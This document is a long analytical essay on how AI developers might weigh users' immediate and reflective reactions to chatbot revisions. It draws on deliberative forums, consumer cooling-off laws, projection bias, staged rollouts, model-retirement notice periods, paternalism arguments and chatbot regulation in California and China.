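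In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan published in advance. Across all participants, those assigned to decide quickly contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those assigned to wait, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. About two thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, as the original study did, the quick group contributed about 10 points more.

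Excluding people who miss the deadline can create such a difference even if time has no effect on how much anyone contributes. Suppose half of the participants are naturally quick and contribute 70% of their money, while the other half are slow and contribute 50%. If the slow people in the hurried group miss the deadline and the researchers drop them, that group's average is 70%. Everyone in the other group can wait ten seconds, so no one is dropped and the average is 60%.

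In other experiments, the same person answers twice. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people respond to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, first under time pressure while memorizing a pattern, and then with as much time as they wanted. Most of those who finally chose to save the larger number had also chosen that the first time. Bago, Rand and Gordon Pennycook (2020) used a similar procedure with news headlines and found that extra time did help, making people less likely to believe false headlines but no less likely to believe true ones.

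A few more seconds can help a reader notice that a headline conflicts with what she already knows, but someone who has already seen the important considerations in a dilemma may have nothing to add. So slower judgements don't always differ from quick ones, and when they do, they aren't always better. These experiments gave people seconds or minutes, so they can't show what a week of thought would do. They do suggest that a developer should give people both time and something to think about, such as an error they had missed or another person's objection.

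### Objections to relying on deliberated opinion

Whoever writes the briefing materials and the questions can influence the result. Participants in Meta's forum considered whether a chatbot should use emotional cues to "offer the greatest potential support". The same cues could help a company keep people talking, and a proposal that described them that way might have received much less support. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in all four countries, including from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Participants may have learned something encouraging, but a technology company would also hope for this result.

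The advisory committee offers some protection against biased materials, and participants who discussed the same topics did not all move in one direction. The share of Spanish participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 37.7% to 53.7%, whereas the average rating in Germany moved the other way. In a stronger test, a company and its critics would each write a version of the briefing and the questions, and the organizers would randomly assign each group to one version. If groups given different versions reached different conclusions, the materials would be responsible for much of the result.

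Discussion can also push people towards extremes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when like-minded people talk to each other, they hear mostly arguments for their own side and adopt stronger positions to fit in. Fishkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing the membership of their groups, providing balanced arguments and keeping answers confidential. The results in Dallas support the design, although the gap between the parties did not close on every proposal and grew slightly on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy.

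In Meta's forum, some groups disagreed more after deliberating. The gap between Brazilian men and women on humanlike chatbots grew from 7.2 to 13.9 percentage points, and younger and older Germans diverged on whether chatbots should be able to give offensive responses. Deliberation can still be useful in such cases. If people understand one another's reasons and still disagree, the developer learns that a single default will not suit everyone.

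Participants also stop resembling the public as they learn. In the United States, the share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or state something false as if it were true, rose from 34.0% to 49.6%. Users who did not attend may still object to a change that participants came to support, and they have not agreed to let participants think for them. The developer can at least publish the arguments that changed participants' minds, so that others can judge whether they find them convincing.

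American chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favorable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Deliberation narrowed this gap only slightly, so the results would also depend on whether a developer sampled users or the general public. A developer could reasonably give users more say over a chatbot's tone, but non-users have as much at stake as users in whether a chatbot may help someone deceive them.

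Discussion also cannot replace experience with chatbots. Most participants in Meta's forum used chatbots for less than an hour a day, if at all, so few could have known what months of daily companionship are like. In Spain, the share who expected chatbots to make people less lonely rose from 43.6% to 54.2%, although results on this question were mixed in the trials described earlier. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, apparently because the forum led some of them to try one. Part of the change in opinion may therefore have come from using chatbots rather than discussing them.

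### A panel on a revision that people have used

When users dispute a revision, a developer could add deliberation to the test described earlier, in which randomly assigned groups use different versions and then choose between them. Suppose the dispute is over a warmer chatbot, and 1,200 randomly chosen users agree to join a panel. Half use the warmer version for eight weeks, and half use the previous one. Independent organizers then randomly choose half of each group to deliberate. At the end, everyone tries both versions and says in confidence which should be the default. The table gives invented results.

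| Version used for eight weeks | Prefer warmer default without deliberation | Prefer warmer default after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 40% | 50% |
| Warmer version | 70% | 52% |

The two groups differ by 30 percentage points without deliberation, but by 2 points after it. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 8 points, so the deliberators' preferences no longer clearly depend on which version they had used. The deliberators are also evenly divided, which is a reason to let each user choose. If 75% of both deliberating groups had preferred the plainer version, the developer would have had good evidence for making it the default.

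The briefing would include real conversations, shared with the users' permission, and wellbeing results from trials of both versions. Supporters and critics of the revision would each write part of the briefing. The groups would question the developer's staff, independent researchers, and people who had been helped or harmed by the new version, including some who had stopped using it. Those witnesses could describe harms too rare to appear among 1,200 participants.

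Attendance would be a problem, since only 39% of the people invited to Meta's forum took part, and those who give up a weekend may differ from those who don't. The organizers could pay participants, offer several dates and survey everyone assigned to deliberate, whether or not they attended. Comparing only the attendees with the whole non-deliberating group would risk the same error as dropping slow players from the cooperation game.

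The organizers should survey both groups again after six months, first reminding a random half of the participants of the arguments. By then, people will have used the chatbot for longer, and some will have forgotten what persuaded them. If the deliberators still prefer the same default, the developer can be more confident in their judgement. If even those who were reminded have changed their minds, they may have learned something from later use that they hadn't learned from eight weeks of use or a weekend of discussion.

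## Delay before a revision takes effect

A deliberating panel takes months, but a company facing thousands of complaints may act within days. It could at least wait before making a revision permanent. Lawmakers already impose a fixed cooling-off period on some hasty decisions. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) distinguishes two forms. A waiting period, such as the one some US states impose on gun buyers, makes the person wait before acting on a choice, while a right to cancel lets them act first and reconsider afterwards. The distinction matters for AI because a developer that waits before fixing a fault leaves users exposed to it.

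### What buyers can undo

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* gives buyers, but not sellers, the right to cancel for any reason until midnight on the third business day after the transaction. A buyer who cancels gets her money back. The rule covers sales, leases and rentals that the seller personally solicits and the buyer agrees to away from the seller's place of business, such as at home or in a temporarily rented room. The purchase must be at least $25 at the buyer's home or $130 elsewhere. The rule exempts real estate, insurance, securities and sales made entirely by mail or telephone, and a buyer who needs emergency repairs can waive her right to cancel.

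The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* lets consumers withdraw within 14 days, without giving a reason, from a contract made at a distance (for instance online) or away from the seller's premises. For services, the period starts on the day of the contract. For goods, it starts on the day the buyer receives them, so that she has time to examine what she bought. If the seller fails to tell her about the right, she gets up to 12 more months.

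Exceptions to the right to withdraw under Article 16 of Directive 2011/83/EU include custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly and hotel bookings for specific dates. A buyer also loses the right for downloads and other digital content if she agreed to immediate access and acknowledged that this would end the right.

Canceling could still be awkward because buyers often had to search for forms or write emails, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on the website or app where the buyer made the contract. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* says the aim is to make withdrawing as easy as buying. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* describes a two-step process that starts with a clearly labeled button.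 The function does not extend the 14-day withdrawal period or widen the range of purchases that buyers can cancel. National adoption was uneven, and Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported shortly before the deadline that Belgium had not yet put the requirement into its own law.

These rules would let many people cancel a new chatbot subscription, but they do not cover a change the company makes six months later. Cancelling also gets the subscriber a refund but does not restore the earlier version of the chatbot.

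### Why a short wait might help

Many people know that they will feel differently later but underestimate how differently. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this projection bias. Let u(c, s) be the value a person gets from c when she is in state s, which might be hunger, anger or calm. If she is now in state s′, her prediction is

predicted value = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

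With α = 0 she predicts correctly, and with α = 1 she assumes that her present tastes will last.

The experiment in which office workers chose a snack for the following week fits this pattern. Among those who could expect to be full when the snack arrived, 42% of hungry choosers picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. Among those who could expect to be hungry, the figures were 78% and 56%. Both groups allowed for the change in their appetite, but not enough. If we use these percentages as a rough measure of value, α is between 0.3 and 0.4.

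Suppose a user would value a chatbot's new default at 2 when calm but at −8 when angry. If her predictions give her current feelings a weight of α = 0.4, then while angry she predicts that its value to her next month will be (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × −8) = −2, so she demands its removal. Once her anger has faded enough that she values the default at −2, her prediction rises to (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × −2) = 0.4, and she correctly favors keeping it even though she is not yet entirely calm. If she would value the default at −1 even when calm, she will still object after the delay, which shows that her objection outlasts her anger.

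A delay helps less when people's tastes change slowly. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which only 15% of high school students who smoked occasionally thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% of such students were. Two weeks of reflection would not have taught them what addiction was like. A new user of a companion chatbot may be just as bad at predicting how attached she will become.

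Even when a wait helps some people, it inconveniences others who had already made up their minds. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, defend rules that greatly help people who would otherwise make a mistake and cost everyone else little. Leaving aside administrative costs and lost profits, such a rule is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

where p is the share of people who would make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them and C is the cost to each of the others. If a three-day wait saves 5% of buyers $200 each and costs the rest $2 each in inconvenience, the average benefit per buyer is $10 and the average cost is $1.90. The case depends on C being small. For someone waiting for a chatbot to stop giving dangerous advice, it is not.

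### How rarely buyers cancel

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, asked American businesses how often customers used their right to cancel. His assistants called 1,875 firms. The 200 that answered questions were mostly home improvement contractors, along with some gyms. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right, 35% said that no customers canceled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that 10% or more did.

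People canceled more often when the seller told them about their right to cancel orally as well as in writing. Among firms that gave only written notice, 53% said customers never canceled, compared with 27% of firms that did both. One merchant avoided the subject because mentioning it might "induce a cancellation". But firms chose whether to mention it, so they may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they pressed customers to buy. Sovern also warns that the firms willing to answer were probably more conscientious than the rest, and that some may have misremembered.

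An earlier survey sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission suggests another explanation, which is that a cooling-off period can give buyers time to calm down without giving them any new information to judge by. In 1981 researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and none of those who had bought something covered by the three-day rule had used it to cancel. About 82% of the buyers had received their purchase after the three days were over. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports Sovern's similar point that people often don't realize they want to cancel until it is too late.

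Few cancellations could also mean that the rule works. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may offer better deals because buyers can back out, or that the rule may do no good. His survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but more than four fifths of the firms that answered a question about cost said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing.

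Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes research in which people offered a cooling-off period kept their original choice even when the alternative was subjectively better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. A developer that lets users return to an old version should therefore not assume that those who don't return approve of the new one, and would learn more by asking them to choose again.

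### Waiting before buying a gun

The best-known evidence that a wait can prevent harm comes from waiting periods for handgun purchases. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examines every change in US state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014, when the typical wait was two to seven days. It compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years, adjusting for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and other factors. Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides and 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides.

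A state might adopt a waiting period for reasons that also affect violence. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides by 6%. Homicides by other means did not rise significantly, so people apparently did not switch weapons. The suicide result is weaker because it did not hold up when the researchers accounted for each state's long-term trend, and some of their analyses suggested that a few people had turned to other methods.

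A later analysis, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, gives less reason for confidence. It estimated effects from the fifth year after a law took effect. Its central estimates were a 1% reduction in gun homicides, with a 95% range from 13% fewer to 14% more, and a 2% reduction in gun suicides, with a range from 9% fewer to 6% more. Both ranges allow for a useful benefit, but the homicide range excludes a fall as large as 17%. On suicide, *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of a reduction.

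Even if Luca and colleagues are right, their result supports delaying irreversible acts. A developer can reverse most changes to a chatbot's tone, so the result is more relevant to steps such as deleting the only copy of a model's weights.

### From a purchase to a revision

Cooling-off rules have a counterpart for most parts of an AI revision, but the differences are large.

| In a cooling-off law | In an AI revision | Where the comparison breaks |
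|---|---|---|
| A buyer reacts to sales pressure | Users react with anger or grief, and staff react to them | The people who are upset are not the people who decide |
| She makes a purchase | The developer changes a default or removes a model | The decision also binds users who disagree |
| The period starts at signing or delivery | It starts when users encounter the change | Users encounter it on different days and may not know that anything changed |
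| Canceling returns the goods and the money | A rollback restores the earlier version | It cannot undo what people did on the chatbot's advice |
| Waiting postpones a purchase or leaves it open to cancellation | Waiting keeps the current behavior in place | That behavior may be what people are complaining about |

A buyer who cancels a vacuum cleaner purchase affects only their own order, but a developer's decision about when to revise a chatbot affects all its users. If the developer waits a month before making the chatbot less cheerful, millions of people who want the change must wait too, including many who never felt any outrage. If it makes the change at once, it imposes it on people who liked the cheerfulness. The developer therefore needs to compare the harm of waiting with the harm of acting too soon.

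Let p be the probability that the complaints are right. Let H be the weekly harm to all users from leaving a bad behavior in place, and L the weekly loss from removing a good one. If the developer can reverse its decision later at little cost, it should act immediately when

pH > (1 − p)L

When H is ten times L, this holds if p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. When H and L are equal, the complaints have to be more likely right than wrong. The estimates will be rough, but they show why a report of dangerous medical advice calls for a shorter delay than a dispute over emoji.

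### A harmful update

OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update within days in April 2025, and a compulsory wait would have made the outcome worse. H was high because the update was affecting people who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice, and L was low because the previous version was available and familiar.

Consumer law supports the same conclusion. A buyer with 14 days to withdraw from a purchase can do so on the first day. OpenAI's update corresponds to the purchase and its rollback to the cancellation, so the reason for patience applied to the update. OpenAI could have treated the update as provisional for some weeks, kept the old version ready to restore, and made someone responsible for deciding whether to keep the new one.

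A rollback is also safer than an improvised fix, because people have already used the earlier version at scale. Engineers who write new behavior overnight to fix one fault may introduce another. A developer could let its staff restore an earlier version immediately but require a fuller review before they release anything new. This rule would need an exception when the earlier version has a serious fault of its own.

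### The removal of a valued model

When a developer removes a model that people value, a notice period lets them save their work, adjust their instructions and test alternatives. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. That may be enough for someone with a few saved prompts but not for someone whose business depends on the model.

Advance notice is less useful for learning whether people will still mind the loss later, because they have not yet lost anything. Projection bias suggests that many will expect to mind for longer than they do. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. In another, people who were waiting for a kidney transplant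 and had not received one a year later had a better quality of life than they had predicted. Losing a chatbot is far less serious, but its users may make the same error.

Their objection could still be right, because a person can adapt to a loss and still have good reason to wish it had not happened. The patients' ability to adapt is not a reason to withhold transplants.

Parallel access, in which the developer offers both versions for a time, lets people compare them, but only if they try the new one. Someone who sticks with the old model out of habit for three months knows little more at the end than at the start, like the buyers whose goods arrived after the third day. The developer could invite her to use the new version for two weeks, let her switch back easily at any time, and then ask which she prefers. It should count the time from her first real use of the new version, as EU law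 counts the withdrawal period for goods from delivery.

If the old model has a known safety fault, the developer could shorten the period of parallel access or limit it to uses that the fault doesn't affect. A user's wish to compare models at leisure doesn't justify exposing other people to a model that handles emergencies badly.

### A lasting change of default

Suppose thousands of users complain that a chatbot is too cold, and the company considers making it warmer for everyone. Because nobody is in danger and the change could last for years, the company can wait and measure users' opinions again before deciding.

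Loewenstein and colleagues explain why haste does more harm when people have repeated chances to act. A person who can buy a product on any day, but cannot easily return it, will tend to buy it on the day she overvalues it most. Across many such products, she will buy too much. A company can likewise change a default in any week, and it seldom reconsiders the change once complaints have died down.

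Suppose most users are content with the current default, but in any week there is a 5% chance that complaints will exceed the level at which the company acts. Over a year, the chance that it acts at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. If the company checks again four weeks later and acts only if complaints exceed that level both times, and the two weeks are unrelated, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9975⁵², or about 12%. Real complaints probably last longer than this assumes, so the second check would protect less, but it would still filter out many brief surges.

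A second measurement also prevents the company from overestimating the effect of its own change. Complaints might rise from 1,000 a week to 5,000 after a famous user posts about the chatbot, then return to 1,000 as people lose interest. A company that changed the default in the week complaints peaked would see them fall by 80% and might conclude that it had solved the problem.

To avoid this, the company could survey a random sample of users in the first week, give half of them the warmer default, and survey the whole sample again after six weeks. The table shows two invented results.

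| Share who want the warmer default | First week | After six weeks with the old default | After six weeks with the warmer default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand fades | 60% | 32% | 35% |
| The demand lasts | 60% | 58% | 64% |

In the first case, the company should keep the default and perhaps offer warmth as a setting. In the second, it has reason to make the change. If the two groups disagreed sharply after six weeks, a deliberative panel could review the question.

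Projection bias affects enthusiasm as well. A company should apply the same test when users love a new version in its first week.

### Rules for slowing a revision

The right delay depends on whether the developer is correcting a behavior, introducing one or taking something away, and there are several designs to choose from.

| Design | What users have in the meantime | Best use | Main weakness |
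|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fix that expires unless the developer confirms it | The corrected behavior | A credible complaint whose merits are unclear | A harmful behavior could return when the fix expires |
| Notice period | The existing version | Retiring a model | People cannot yet judge how they will manage without it |
| Staged rollout | Different versions for different users | Introducing a behavior with uncertain effects | Early stages can miss rare harms |
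| Right to keep the old version for a time | A choice of versions | Changes of style or manner | Running old models is costly, and their faults remain in use |

An expiry date reverses the burden of proof for a hurried change, which would normally stay in force until someone questioned it. To keep the change, the developer has to look at evidence collected after the surge and decide again. Legislators have used temporary rules in this way. The Brady Act's five-day wait, for example, was an interim measure that ended in November 1998, when an instant background check system replaced it. For AI, automatic expiry suits a fix to tone, but a fix that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm should stay in force until reviewers find a better one.

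Harrison's research suggests that a fix should end unless the developer acts to keep it. If it became permanent unless users objected again, most of them would probably do nothing, whatever they thought of it.

A staged rollout limits harm while the developer learns an update's effects. In the earlier example of an update that seriously harms one user in a million, releasing it first to 1% of users would harm about 5 people instead of 500. Each stage must last long enough for the developer to find those cases, and the two-day rollout of April 2025 was too short for that. A slow rollout works poorly for urgent corrections, since most users would keep the faulty version until the end of the rollout.

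The developer should write these rules before it needs them. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that people adopt rules such as never buying a car on a first visit to a dealer because they know their feelings in the showroom will mislead them. A company's executives are in a similar position when they are reading many angry posts.

Developers had adopted parts of these designs by late 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it told paying users they could keep choosing GPT-5 for three months, to give them time to compare the two. It set the same period for GPT-5.1 after releasing GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT exactly three months later. Free users did not get this choice. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It has also committed to preserving the weights of such models, which keeps retirement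 reversible but does not give users access to retired models. Neither company appears to have a general rule that a change made after a public backlash expires unless later evidence supports it.

European law comes closest to a right to keep an old version. Directive 2019/770, on digital content and services, covers changes that go beyond keeping a service in line with its contract. The provider must have a valid reason set out in the contract, charge nothing extra and inform the consumer clearly. If the change harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, she can end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the provider lets her keep the service unchanged at no extra cost. The provider chooses whether to offer the old version or let her leave. A court could easily find more than minor harm if an update removed a feature she used for work. It is harder to predict how a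 court would treat a chatbot that does everything it did before but sounds different.

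## Who may decide that a reaction does not count

A developer that waits for anger to fade, or withholds a flattering version that users prefer, has decided that some of their reactions should not determine how its system behaves. If it does this for their own good and without their agreement, it is acting paternalistically. The paternalism objection is that talk of reflective values makes this too easy:

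1. By appealing to users' reflective values, a developer can override what they say they want.
2. The developer cannot observe those values directly.
3. It has commercial and legal interests in which values it attributes to users.
4. It can therefore use the appeal to justify whatever it already prefers.

A company could call users' attachment to an old model a dependency if it wanted to stop paying for the model, or a considered wish for companionship if it wanted longer conversations.

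### Testing the objection

A developer who doubts that a user's wish is reflective can give her the missing information and ask her again instead of overriding the wish. In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall. If a fall is possible but not certain, Mill thinks others should warn the man and let him decide. Similarly, a developer could interrupt a user who doesn't know that a chatbot has misled her, but should accept her choice once she knows.

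Mill made an exception for children, delirious people, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. A company could stretch that exception to cover almost anyone grieving for a chatbot. The objection is therefore strongest when the company decides both that a user is not thinking clearly and what she would want if she were thinking clearly.

Nobody can observe reflective values directly, but later ratings, informed choices and deliberation provide indirect evidence. However, a company can pick whichever measure supports what it already wanted, unless it has to name the measure before seeing any results, as in a trial with a published plan.

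Developers acknowledge some of their interests. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its chatbot to behave, says that the company's more specific guidelines may reflect "commercial viability, legal constraints, or reputational factors". Anthropic may use some of these guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. When OpenAI described the Model Spec in March 2026, it listed keeping its "license to operate" as one of three goals, alongside empowering users and developers and preventing serious harm.

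These interests do not always favor paternalism. A company has a reason to indulge users if it wants to keep them, and a reason to restrict them if it fears lawsuits. Its decision to override users' reactions is more credible when it loses money by doing so than when it saves money. Companies can also use momentary preferences as an excuse, as when OpenAI explained its launch of the flattering April 2025 update by saying that users liked it. The objection is a good reason not to let a company judge alone what people would want on reflection, but it is not a reason to follow every reaction.

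### Published commitments and a case that divides them

Anthropic comes closest to adopting reflective values as a standard. It writes, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who wants a piece of code but does not want to learn to write it. It also wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Anthropic worries that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

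OpenAI says it aims to optimize responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". In October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behavior that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". Neither users nor developers can override this section, because OpenAI placed it at the root level. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around "faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care", according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The announcement does not mention the section on real-world ties.

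OpenAI has also promised adults more freedom. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the plan at a time of scrutiny over the chatbot's effects on users. Altman wrote that OpenAI was not trying to be "the world's moral police", according to *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The company planned to begin in December, but in late January 2026 it was still working towards a version for adults based on "the principle of treating adults like adults".

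Suppose a 50-year-old woman lives alone and talks to a chatbot every evening. She has read the research on attachment and loneliness. In her settings, she asks the chatbot to talk like a close friend and never to suggest that she spend time with other people or see a therapist.

| Commitment | For doing as she asks | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | She endorses her reliance, and users may decide matters "within their own life and purview" | Claude should show that it cares about her having "other beneficial sources of support" |
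| OpenAI's section on real-world ties, as introduced in 2025 | She asks the chatbot not to raise the subject, which is different from asking it to encourage isolation | Its silence could still add to her isolation, and she cannot override a root-level section |
| OpenAI's principle about adults | She is an informed adult | OpenAI promises freedom only "within appropriate safeguards" |

How the chatbot should respond depends largely on whether her reliance is unhealthy. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, according to Search Engine Journal. The chatbot could reasonably grant her request if she works, sleeps well and sees her sister on Sundays, but it has reason to speak up if she has stopped going to work. The conversations may not show which is true, and questioning her closely enough to find out would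 be intrusive.

The commitments conflict more sharply if she asks the chatbot to write an excuse for declining her sister's dinner invitation. Treating her as an adult favors writing it. The section on real-world ties gives the chatbot a reason to ask whether she would like to go. It could honor both commitments by asking once, then writing the excuse if she still wants it. An earlier version of the Model Spec, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), supports this approach, since it let the assistant "politely push back" when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". However, asking every time would mean refusing to accept her answer.

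### Letting each user choose

A developer could avoid many of these judgements by letting people choose their chatbot's manner. ChatGPT users can already select a base style such as "Friendly". Malik (2025) reports in *ChatGPT To Get Kinky?* that Altman promised more human-like behavior "only if you want it, not because we are usage maxxing".

The economist Robert Sugden, who also criticizes the idea of an inner rational agent, defends this kind of freedom in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He thinks economists should ask which arrangements each person could accept for themselves, instead of advising an imagined planner who corrects people's preferences. People have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable or inconsistent. A menu that contains everything on another menu and something more offers a person at least as much opportunity,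 and we can make this comparison without discovering her true preferences.

On Sugden's view, a user who chooses a warm chatbot in May and a plain one in June has not made an error that the company needs to correct. She can treat both choices as her own, including the one she regrets. Sugden would also object if the company removed the warm option because its researchers had concluded that people did not really want it. But he bases his account on exchanges that benefit both sides, so a company would not have to keep an old model running at a loss.

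Some people would rather have fewer options, because they know which one will tempt them. Sugden thinks such wishes are less common than many behavioral economists suppose. A developer can serve these people by adding an option to lock a setting. For example, someone who regrets her late conversations with a companion persona could block it after eleven at night, with a day's wait before she can lift the block.

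Choosing a setting can itself express a momentary preference. A user might turn on constant reassurance after an argument and leave it on for a year. She might also choose flattery, which the results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest could leave her less satisfied with human company. A developer could ask users to confirm such settings after a month, when they have some experience of the effects. It would have to ask about the settings it likes too, or the requests would become a way of steering people.

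The company also controls what each setting does. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking by default because users preferred faster responses. It accidentally reduced the longer "Extended" setting too, and did not restore it until 4 February. For more than three weeks, the model spent less time thinking even for people who had deliberately chosen slower, more thorough answers.

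Personalization offers even less protection to people outside the conversation. If a man chooses an adviser that always takes his side, his wife has to live with the results. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice made people less willing to repair a conflict, so even a choice of tone can affect someone who had no part in choosing it. Restricting the adviser for the wife's sake is not paternalism towards the husband, and his informed consent does not settle whether the restriction is justified.

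OpenAI gives users different amounts of control over different behaviors. The model can infer a preferred tone from the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. Users cannot change the hard rules. Requiring an explicit request is a sensible precaution for behavior such as one-sided advice, because the user at least knows the advice is one-sided, although the other people it affects still don't.

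### Leaving the decision to public authorities

A legislature or regulator could decide which wishes a companion chatbot may satisfy. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, mostly leaves adults free to choose. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referring users at risk to crisis services.

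The law adds requirements when the operator knows that a user is a minor. By default, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the child. The law's grounds are deception, danger to life and the protection of children, none of which requires the state to know what a competent adult would want on reflection. Before passing the bill, lawmakers removed a proposed ban on rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage compulsive use.

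China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published in December 2025 went much further than California's law. It proposed that providers:

- remind anyone who had used a service continuously for two hours to take a break;
- assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction;
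- not design services to replace social contact or encourage addiction;
- not simulate the relatives of elderly users.

The draft would have overridden some wishes that adults might hold after careful thought. An elderly widower, for example, could not have had a chatbot that imitated his late wife, even if he understood exactly what he was getting. The grounds for the rules included national security and the public interest as well as users' health and rights. The draft also required providers to respect "core socialist values".

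Public authorities therefore face a version of the paternalism objection too. A regulator cannot observe people's reflective values any more directly than a company can, and it may have political interests in what people talk about. Unlike a company, however, it can bind every provider to the same rule, so that none loses customers by being more careful than its competitors. A legislature also has a better claim than a company to decide for everyone if citizens can vote it out and challenge its laws in court. These checks are much stronger in California than in China.

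### Safeguards against abuse

A company that overrides a widespread reaction should publish its reasons. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a tool for transparency and accountability, and Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* notes that outsiders who can see the intended behavior know what to try to change. But people can only use reasons they can understand. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic considers its constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have written a more suitable version. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, which would give it less freedom to interpret them as it likes.

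General principles also do not explain particular changes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in ordinary chats for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, but left the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans unchanged. In its short announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for the difference and no evidence about what either group wanted. The change may well have been right, but a user who preferred the old manner had no stated reason or evidence to dispute.

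Outsiders also need evidence they can check. OpenAI's alignment blog reports that compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in the company's own tests. *SpecEval* (2025) evaluates models against their developers' specifications and describes significant gaps between promised and actual behavior. Such tests can show whether a model follows a rule but not whether users would endorse the rule on reflection. To show that, the company would have to release the results of its surveys, trials or panels, including unfavorable results.

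Users should also be able to appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial model. When an online platform removes a user's post, it generally has to explain why, and larger platforms must let the user complain and take the dispute to a certified outside body. For a chatbot, individual appeals would suit mistakes about a particular user, but a change that affects everyone would need a collective appeal, for instance to an independent panel that could make the company restore an option while the panel reviewed the evidence.

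Finally, a company should need stronger evidence to override an informed adult than to choose an ordinary default. Let p be the probability that she would reject the behavior on reflection, H the harm that the company prevents if she would, and L what she loses if she wouldn't. A heavier burden of proof multiplies the loss by some number m greater than 1, so that the company may intervene only when

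pH > m(1 − p)L

If H and L are equal and m is 4, the company must be more than 80% sure that she would reject the behavior, rather than 50%. If H is 20 times L, about 17% is enough, so the company could still stop a chatbot from encouraging her to give up a vital medicine. The right value of m depends on how much adults' freedom matters, which no survey can measure. A public body could set m in advance, so that a company could not lower it whenever it wanted to intervene.

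The burden should also be heavier for removing an option than for adding a warning, because removal denies an informed adult the choice, while a warning takes her only a few seconds to read. The multiplier would not apply to restrictions that protect someone else, because those need a different justification.

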